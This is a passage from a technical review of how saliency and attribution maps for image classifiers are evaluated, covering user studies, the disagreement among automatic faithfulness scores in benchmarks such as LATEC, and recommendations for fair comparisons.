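They also review an earlier experiment in which 1,150 people made drawings for a program to recognise. When the program failed to recognise a drawing, seeing other people's drawings of the same object raised participants' ratings of their own understanding of the program, but seeing similar drawings of other objects did not. The helpful drawings came from the correct class, whereas the similar images in the ImageNet experiment came from the predicted class.

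### Automatic scores and people's performance

Researchers would not need user studies if an automatic score could predict how helpful a map will be. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether three localisation scores could do this. They calculated how closely each map's score was related to participants' accuracy on that image, across 150 correctly classified images per dataset.

| Localisation score | Correlation with accuracy, Grad-CAM on ImageNet |
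|---|---|
| Intersection over union | 0.22 |
| Pointing game | 0.21 |
| Box localisation | 0.15 |

The correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07 for Extremal Perturbation on ImageNet and for both methods on dogs. Even the highest correlation overall, 0.22, accounts for only about 5% of the variation in accuracy. Participants often judged an answer correctly even though the map had missed the object.

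The study's design may have made the correlations look weaker than they are. Only about two people saw each combination of image and explanation, so the accuracy for an image was usually 0, 50 or 100% and depended heavily on chance. Participants were also right about most of these images, so a good map could not raise accuracy much. Misclassified images would leave more room for improvement, but Nguyen and colleagues excluded them because the boxes mark the labelled class.

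Other studies found similar results with different measures. In *HIVE*, three localisation scores had almost no correlation with how confident participants were in a prediction. Colin and colleagues compared usefulness with the deletion score and found no positive relationship. Some of the least useful methods on the husky and leaf tasks had among the best deletion scores. This comparison covers only six methods on two tasks where maps helped, and the deletion score may be an imperfect measure of faithfulness. The comparison suggests that a better deletion score doesn't predict what people will learn, but it doesn't show that faithful maps are useless.

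Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, compared different kinds of evaluation most directly. They showed 166 people maps from Grad-CAM, LIME or guided backpropagation and asked them, among other things, to estimate the classifier's accuracy. Guided backpropagation had the best automatic scores, but Grad-CAM helped people most. Trust and satisfaction did not differ between the groups. Some automatic scores were related to people's understanding, but often in the opposite direction from the one expected.

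Guided backpropagation's maps changed little when researchers replaced a network's weights with random ones, so its good scores are another reason not to rely on one family of automatic tests. However, Kares and colleagues had no group without maps, so they can conclude that Grad-CAM was better than the other two methods, but not that it was better than showing no map.

Researchers can run a more controlled experiment by varying the quality of the map on purpose. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) does this with a simulated time-series classifier, where the researchers know exactly which stretch of the data determines the answer. They show different groups heatmaps that overlap with this stretch by 100, 85, 70 or 55%, and measure how well people learn to predict the classifier's answers. With images, the same design would require a network whose evidence is known, such as one with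 a planted cue.

### How far these results apply

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of attribution maps for images, 47 of which compared showing a map with showing no explanation. In at least one comparison, 55.3% of these 47 studies found a benefit, 29.8% found harm and 70.2% found no effect. The groups overlap because many studies had several results. The choice of attribution method made little difference.

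The task made more difference. Usually, maps helped people judge the network (for example, predict its answers) only when it was wrong, and helped them classify the image themselves only when it was right. The results of Nguyen and colleagues fit the second pattern, but those of Shen and Huang go against the first. In the summary of the journal version, *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025), Müller reports only that the AI's accuracy strongly affected the results. Müller included small and weak studies on purpose, and only 52.9% of the 68 reported any statistical analysis, so the percentages show how much the findings vary rather than how large the typical effect is.

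Some of the null results may also come from crude measurements. *Debiased-CAM to mitigate systematic error with faithful visual explanations of machine learning* (2022) points out that people can guess the answers to yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, and that such questions do not record a second choice. Participants in its study instead rated how likely they thought different labels were. A map that raised someone's belief in the right class from 20% to 45% would count as a success by this measure but could leave a yes-or-no answer unchanged.

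Hiding class names has a similar drawback. It ensures that people use the explanation, but real users normally know the network's answer. Someone who sees the word "shovel" next to a map of a lawn may become suspicious, but they can't make that comparison if they see only the highlighted lawn. Results with hidden names therefore measure how informative the maps are on their own, and people may use the maps differently in practice.

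These experiments used old networks. The ResNet-34 that Nguyen and colleagues used classifies 73.31% of the validation images correctly, and most of the other experiments used networks of the same generation. When more accurate networks make errors, they mostly confuse similar classes, as the review of ViT-3B found. If that holds generally, the discouraging results for dogs and foxes are a better guide to current networks than the success with huskies and wolves.

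Studies from 2025 and 2026 have not overturned the main findings, but one suggests that better examples can help people notice mistakes. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) compared ordinary nearest neighbours with examples chosen by a feature-guided method. When the classifier was wrong, participants rated its answers as less correct with the new examples (2.49 on average) than with the ordinary ones (2.83). Ratings of right answers were almost the same (4.33 and 4.35). The new method therefore made people more sceptical only of wrong answers, which none of the maps in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues did.

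People may also fail to recognise mistakes from maps because the maps contain little information about them. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested this without participants, on 303,768 decisions by each of two classifiers for chest X-rays. They measured how strongly each map concentrated on a relevant part of the chest, and added this measure to an error detector that used the classifier's confidence. This never raised the detector's score by more than 0.011, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For one classifier, maps that concentrated more on the relevant area tended to accompany correct answers at one hospital but wrong answers at another, so a rule learned at the first hospital made the detector worse at the second. A person may notice things in a map that this measure misses, but a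 user who trusts maps that highlight the expected place would follow much the same rule.

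## Large comparisons of methods, and whether the scores agree

Most of the studies described so far compare a few attribution methods on a few networks, and the best method depends on the kind of test. Several research groups have therefore compared many methods across many networks and automatic scores to find out which do well in general. The best method also differs between their benchmarks, partly because the scores disagree and an average can hide the disagreement.

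### The main benchmarks

Klein, Lüth and colleagues published the largest benchmark, LATEC, in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024). It covers 17 methods and 20 measures: eleven of faithfulness, six of robustness (whether a map stays the same when the image changes slightly) and three of complexity (whether a map concentrates on few pixels). For two-dimensional images, they used two convolutional networks and a transformer on ImageNet, satellite pictures and eye scans. They scored every combination on 50 images per dataset.

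The same year, *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, by Duan, Li and colleagues, compared eight methods using only removal tests. The tests covered six convolutional networks and four datasets, and removed either the most or the least important pixels first. This gave 26 test cases, six of them on ImageNet.

Gevaert and colleagues applied 14 measures to eight datasets, from handwritten digits to ImageNet. *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2022) tested nine methods on 12 ImageNet networks with the pointing game, box localisation, insertion and deletion. *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 methods on ResNet-50, ViT-Base and CLIP, using six measures, 5,000 ImageNet validation images and ten sets of medical images.

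The table shows the best and weakest methods. The figures are average ranks, where lower is better, except those from Duan and colleagues, which are scores where higher is better.

| Benchmark | Best | Weakest |
|---|---|---|
| Klein and colleagues, faithfulness, all flat images | DeepLIFT SHAP 4.8, Expected Gradients 5.9 | LIME 14.7, KernelSHAP 14.3 |
| Klein and colleagues, faithfulness, ImageNet only | Grad-CAM, Score-CAM, Expected Gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP, all 6 | LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation, both 13 |
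| Klein and colleagues, robustness, all flat images | Expected Gradients 4.2, plain gradient 5.5 | LIME and KernelSHAP, both 14.5 |
| Duan and colleagues | gradient times input 2.32, Integrated Gradients 2.07 | deconvolution −3.97, Guided Grad-CAM −0.97 |
| Nourelahi and colleagues | Grad-CAM and RISE, in the top three on all four measures | Meaningful Perturbation |
| Kowsar and colleagues, ImageNet, ResNet-50 | guided backpropagation 3.83, Grad-CAM 4.50 | plain gradient 9.50 |
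| Kowsar and colleagues, ImageNet, ViT-Base | Grad-CAM and smoothed Integrated Gradients, both 3.33 | guided backpropagation 8.67 |
| Kowsar and colleagues, ImageNet, CLIP | IG-IDGI 3.33, smoothed Integrated Gradients 3.50 | random-direction Integrated Gradients 8.50 |

Expected Gradients is another name for GradientSHAP, which is related to Integrated Gradients. DeepLIFT compares each unit's response with its response to a reference image, and DeepLIFT SHAP averages this over several references. KernelSHAP fits a linear model, as LIME does, to estimate SHAP values. Meaningful Perturbation is the predecessor of Extremal Perturbation, and IG-IDGI is a version of Integrated Gradients that filters out noise at every step.

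LIME's last place in LATEC may be unfair. Klein and colleagues divided each image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and fitted LIME's linear model to only ten altered copies of the image. A standard photograph has 196 such squares, and ten runs of the network are too few to determine which of them matter. KernelSHAP had the same limit of ten. Petsiuk and colleagues had used 1,000 runs for LIME. Klein and colleagues checked how much such settings matter only for the five top-ranked methods.

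Kowsar and colleagues published two conflicting sets of average ranks for ImageNet. In the main text, Grad-CAM leads on ResNet-50 with 2.67 and SmoothGrad leads on CLIP with 2.83. The table above uses the averages from the supplement, which match the individual scores printed beside them.

### How an average rank can hide a reversal

Scores on different scales cannot simply be averaged, so researchers usually rank the methods on each measure and average the ranks. This can go wrong, as an invented example with three methods shows.

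| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Rank | Deletion (lower is better) | Rank | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 1 | 0.16 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 0.50 | 2 | 0.11 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0.48 | 3 | 0.10 | 1 | 2 |

All three methods tie, although A is either the best or the worst and B is always in the middle. The ranks also hide the fact that A leads by a wide margin on insertion while B and C are almost equal. The usual way to detect such a reversal is the rank correlation between the measures. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of method $i$ and there are $n$ methods without ties, it is

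$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Here the differences are −2, 0 and 2, so $\rho=1-48/24=-1$, a complete reversal.

In LATEC, Integrated Gradients and LRP Attention both have an average faithfulness rank of 7.5. But LRP Attention, a method for transformers that combines attention weights with layer-wise relevance propagation, came first on three of the 11 measures and 16th or 17th on three others. Its ranks have a standard deviation of 6.0, compared with about 4.9 for ranks drawn at random from 1 to 17. Klein and colleagues print the standard deviation next to each average, so readers can see how much the measures disagree.

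An average also depends on which measures it includes. If a third measure in the invented example repeated the insertion ranking, A would win with an average of 1.67. Two of the six measures in the 2026 comparison, PIC and AIC, also overlap. Both restore regions to a blurred image in the map's order. PIC tracks the network's confidence and AIC tracks whether its answer is right, yet their published values are identical for every method and network, so the average counts the same result twice. Counting it once changes Grad-CAM's average on ResNet-50 from 4.50 to 5.20 and moves Grad-CAM from second place to a tie for third.

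LATEC has a milder form of this problem. Three of its six robustness measures are variants of one idea and rank the methods almost identically, with Expected Gradients first on all three. If the three counted as one measure, Expected Gradients' average rank would be 5.8 instead of 4.2, still the best but close to guided backpropagation's 6.3.

Duan and colleagues combine their 26 rankings differently. For each pair of methods $a$ and $b$, they calculate the share $p_{ab}$ of test cases in which $a$ ranks higher. They then look for scores $\kappa$ such that

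$$\kappa_a-\kappa_b=\log\frac{p_{ab}}{1-p_{ab}}.$$

Eight methods give 28 such equations, which the scores can usually fit only approximately. The gap of 0.25 between gradient times input and Integrated Gradients corresponds to winning about 56% of the test cases, which is hardly better than a tie. Deconvolution's last place is much clearer, since its gap to the winner corresponds to losing almost every test case. The eight scores add up to zero, so a positive score shows that a method did better than the average of these eight, but not that it did better than chance.

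### What agreement between measures shows

Klein and colleagues tested whether the measures within a group agreed on a method's rank more closely than random ranks would. The faithfulness measures did so in only 44% of cases on average. They always met this standard for Expected Gradients and never for occlusion.

The researchers traced the disagreement about occlusion to its similarity to one of the tests, since both replace square regions. Occlusion ranked third on that test, but 16th on pixel flipping and 15th on deletion, which remove pixels in small steps. A method gains a similar advantage when its reference image matches the fill of a removal test.

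Agreement between the same two measures can differ from one benchmark to another. In the published LATEC ranks for flat images, insertion and deletion have a rank correlation of 0.81. In the ImageNet scores of Kowsar and colleagues, the correlation is −0.15 on ResNet-50, 0.46 on ViT-Base and 0.19 on CLIP. With only 11 methods, none of these three values is clearly different from zero. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM had the best insertion score, 0.630, and the worst deletion score, 0.165.

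The benchmarks used different methods, networks and settings, any of which could explain this. The calculations may also differ. In one place, the LATEC appendix describes insertion and deletion as correlations between the map's values and the change in the prediction, rather than as areas under a curve.

Two tests with the same bias will agree, so a high correlation doesn't prove that either is valid. Pixel flipping, insertion and deletion ranked methods similarly in LATEC, but all three feed the network unnatural images. A low correlation is equally hard to interpret. Klein and colleagues found that ROAD, which was designed to make missing pixels less noticeable, correlated negatively with these tests. ROAD may have corrected their bias or introduced its own, such as the preference for blurred maps that Song and colleagues found. To find out which, researchers need images or networks in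 which the evidence is known.

### Changing the network or the dataset

Klein et al. conclude that rankings of methods usually carry over from one dataset or network to another, but Duan et al. and Gevaert et al. conclude that they often do not.

Duan and colleagues compared rankings for three networks on three datasets, counting a rank correlation above 0.8 as strong. The correlation was strong in two of 18 comparisons when they changed only the network, and in five of 18 when they changed only the dataset. Removing the most important pixels first and removing the least important first never gave strongly correlated rankings on the same network and dataset. ROAD also produced no strong correlations in a smaller test with four cases.

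These differences are probably not just noise. When Duan and colleagues repeated the tests at several stages of training the same network, the ranking of the methods hardly changed. But successive stages of one network have much in common, so this is a weaker check than training a new network from scratch.

The two conclusions are easier to reconcile given that Klein and colleagues compared averages over 11 faithfulness measures, in which opposite changes can cancel out, while Duan and colleagues compared single rankings. Even the averages in LATEC are not always stable across datasets. The average rank of Expected Gradients ranged only from 5 to 6 across the three datasets and that of DeepLIFT SHAP from 6 to 7, but Grad-CAM ranged from 6 on ImageNet to 10 on satellite pictures. Raw attention had an average rank of 12 on ImageNet and 7 on eye scans.

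In the 2026 comparison, guided backpropagation was the best method on ResNet-50 and the worst on ViT-Base, probably because it was equivalent to the plain gradient on ViT-Base. The two methods differ only in how they handle ReLU steps, and ViT-Base and CLIP use a different function in place of ReLU. On both transformers, guided backpropagation's insertion, deletion and PIC scores are identical to the plain gradient's.

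Grad-CAM was among the three best methods on ImageNet for all three networks, according to the supplement. But on CT scans, its average rank with ResNet-50 was about 8 out of 11, so its good results on everyday photographs don't guarantee good results on other images.

LATEC's most consistent finding is that Expected Gradients does well, but this too depends on the choice of test. In the stability tests by Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, it came third of four methods, well behind Grad-CAM. Gevaert and colleagues found that more elaborate methods are not always worth the extra computation. On some datasets, DeepLIFT SHAP did no better than the simpler DeepLIFT.

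### Maps without information as controls

A ranking always has a first place, even if every method is useless. A control shows whether a good score means anything. The simplest is a random map, and Gevaert and colleagues compared every method with one, using a paired t-test. For each image, they subtracted the random map's score from the method's score. If the average difference over $N$ images is $\bar d$ and the standard deviation of the differences is $s$, then

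$$t=\frac{\bar d}{s/\sqrt N}.$$

With 256 images per dataset, an average advantage of about one eighth of a standard deviation is significant at the usual 5% level. A method that passes this test is therefore better than random, but perhaps only slightly.

LATEC has no such control. Klein and colleagues say they wanted to compare methods with one another, not to establish how faithful any of them is. Kowsar and colleagues included random-direction Integrated Gradients as a lower bound, but it still uses the network's gradients, so it contains some information about the network. It scored better on deletion than Grad-CAM on ResNet-50, 0.082 against 0.165. Either Grad-CAM is worse than a method chosen to be poor, or deletion penalises its smooth, compact maps. The second explanation fits the earlier finding that removing pixels at random lowered a network's score faster than removing them in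 Grad-CAM's order.

Random pixels are therefore not a sufficient control. A smooth random map would show how much of a score comes from smoothness alone. For localisation scores, Nourelahi and colleagues mention a Gaussian blob in the centre of the picture, which depends on neither the photograph nor the network. On ImageNet, this blob localises the object correctly about 52% of the time, so they left out images in which the object's box covers more than half of the picture.

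HalfCAM, the nearly constant map that did well on average drop and ADCC, is a different kind of control, because its designers chose it to exploit a weakness in particular formulas. Controls are more convincing when they differ from the real maps only in lacking information about the prediction.

### How the network's confidence affects the scores

Nourelahi and colleagues found that insertion and deletion can lead to opposite conclusions about which networks are easier to explain. They compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, which learn from images slightly altered to cause mistakes. This training makes a network harder to fool but also less confident. On images that both networks classified correctly, average confidence was 0.89 for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.56 for an adversarially trained one.

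The ordinary networks had better insertion scores and the adversarially trained networks had better deletion scores for every family of attribution methods tested. Both scores correlated strongly with the networks' average confidence. The pointing game and box localisation, which do not use confidence, showed no significant difference between the two kinds of network, except that gradient-based methods did better on the adversarially trained ones.

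Arithmetic explains most of this pattern. Suppose a map is equally good for both networks, so that the areas under the insertion and deletion curves are always 60% and 20% of the starting probability, respectively.

| | Starting probability | Insertion | Deletion | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
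| Either network, divided by its starting probability | 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Insertion makes the maps of the ordinary network look better, and deletion makes them look worse. Subtracting one score from the other does not fix this, because the difference is also proportional to confidence. Real curves may also differ in shape, so confidence may not be the whole explanation.

The same arithmetic should apply to misclassified images, on which networks are usually less confident, but this is an inference that Nourelahi and colleagues did not test directly. They found similar patterns on random images and on correctly classified ones, but the averages for random images mix right and wrong predictions.

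Lower confidence also gives mistakes less weight in an average over all images, which can change which method scores best. In the next invented example, the network classifies 75 images correctly with a probability of 0.90 and misclassifies 25 with a probability of 0.45. The second and third columns give the insertion area as a share of the starting probability.

| Method | Right predictions | Wrong predictions | Usual average insertion score | Average after dividing by starting probability |
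|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.484 | 0.588 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.473 | 0.600 |

Method A wins the usual comparison, although it is much worse than Method B at explaining mistakes. Dividing each curve by its starting probability puts B narrowly ahead. A developer who wants to study mistakes would see from separate averages for right and wrong predictions, but not from either overall average, that B is far better for that purpose.

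### Misclassified images in the benchmarks

The large benchmarks contain little evidence about misclassified images. Gevaert and colleagues scored only correctly classified images, as did Kowsar and colleagues, who reason that explanations are more stable when the network is reliable and name wrong predictions as a subject for further work. Klein and colleagues rank 17 methods by their median scores over 50 images per dataset. If a network misclassifies a quarter of those images, only about a dozen are mistakes, which is too few to rank that many methods.

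Duan and colleagues make maps for the predicted class but measure the network's accuracy against the labelled class. Like ROAR, their test that removes the most important pixels first can therefore penalise a map that finds the cause of a mistake.

One measure used by Gevaert and colleagues, impact coverage, tests explanations of wrong answers, although the mistakes are artificial. They paste an adversarial patch, a small pattern designed to change the network's answer, onto an image that the network had classified correctly. If the answer changes, the patch must have caused it, so a map for the new answer should highlight the patch. To compute the score, they select as many of the map's top-ranked pixels as there are pixels in the patch, then divide the area where the two overlap by the total area they cover.

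The evaluator knows that the patch caused the mistake, whereas the cause of an ordinary mistake is unknown. But Gevaert and colleagues point out that the network may not need the whole patch, and that such patches usually have strong contrasts. A method that just highlights high-contrast areas could therefore score well. A good score is also weak evidence that a method would explain natural errors between similar dog breeds, where nothing as conspicuous as a patch separates the classes.

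### Two replies to the disagreement

Gevaert and colleagues argue that the measures capture different properties, so people should choose one that fits their purpose. They also recommend running the measures again for each new use. When the classifier is wrong, for example, insertion for the predicted class and a contrastive test measure different things, so a single ranking of methods doesn't have to cover both.

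The other reply is that some measures are invalid and researchers should stop using them. The complexity measures in LATEC, for example, agree almost perfectly with one another, but they give higher complexity scores to Grad-CAM's smooth maps than to scattered maps from layer-wise relevance propagation. Klein and colleagues explain that the formulas treat every pixel separately, without accounting for whether highlighted pixels lie together. They doubt that the formulas match what people mean by a simple explanation and call for better measures or studies with people.

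Both replies are partly right, but the second takes priority. The purpose of an evaluation can guide the choice between insertion and a contrastive test, but it doesn't justify keeping a measure that rewards an empty map. Averaging a faulty measure with many others doesn't help either. Duan and colleagues expect the bias from removing pixels to become more neutral as the number of test cases grows. That would work if the bias varied in direction between cases. If nearly every removal test penalises compact maps, adding more such tests will make the error look more certain without reducing it.

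A sensible way to choose a measure is to first discard those that fail controls, then check the rest on networks with planted cues, and finally pick one that suits the purpose of the evaluation. A measure that passes these checks may still not work for natural mistakes, but failing them is a strong reason to distrust it.

### What a fair comparison should report

Readers need several details to interpret a ranking, especially if they want to know which method explains mistakes:

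- The target class of the maps and the class whose score the test tracks. These may differ, as they do in the benchmark by Duan and colleagues.
- The fill, the size of each removal step and the settings of every method. LIME with ten runs is hardly the same method as LIME with 1,000.
- How the researchers selected the images, including whether they required a correct prediction and whether they used the original or corrected labels.
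- The scores of random, smooth and centred control maps on the same images.
- The result for each measure, along with any average rank and the spread of the ranks behind it.
- Separate results for right and wrong predictions, with the number of images and the average starting probability in each group.

For wrong predictions, the report should also separate mistakes between similar classes from other mistakes. Otherwise, a benchmark could make a method appear to work well on errors in general when it works only on those with an obvious cause, such as a second object in the picture.
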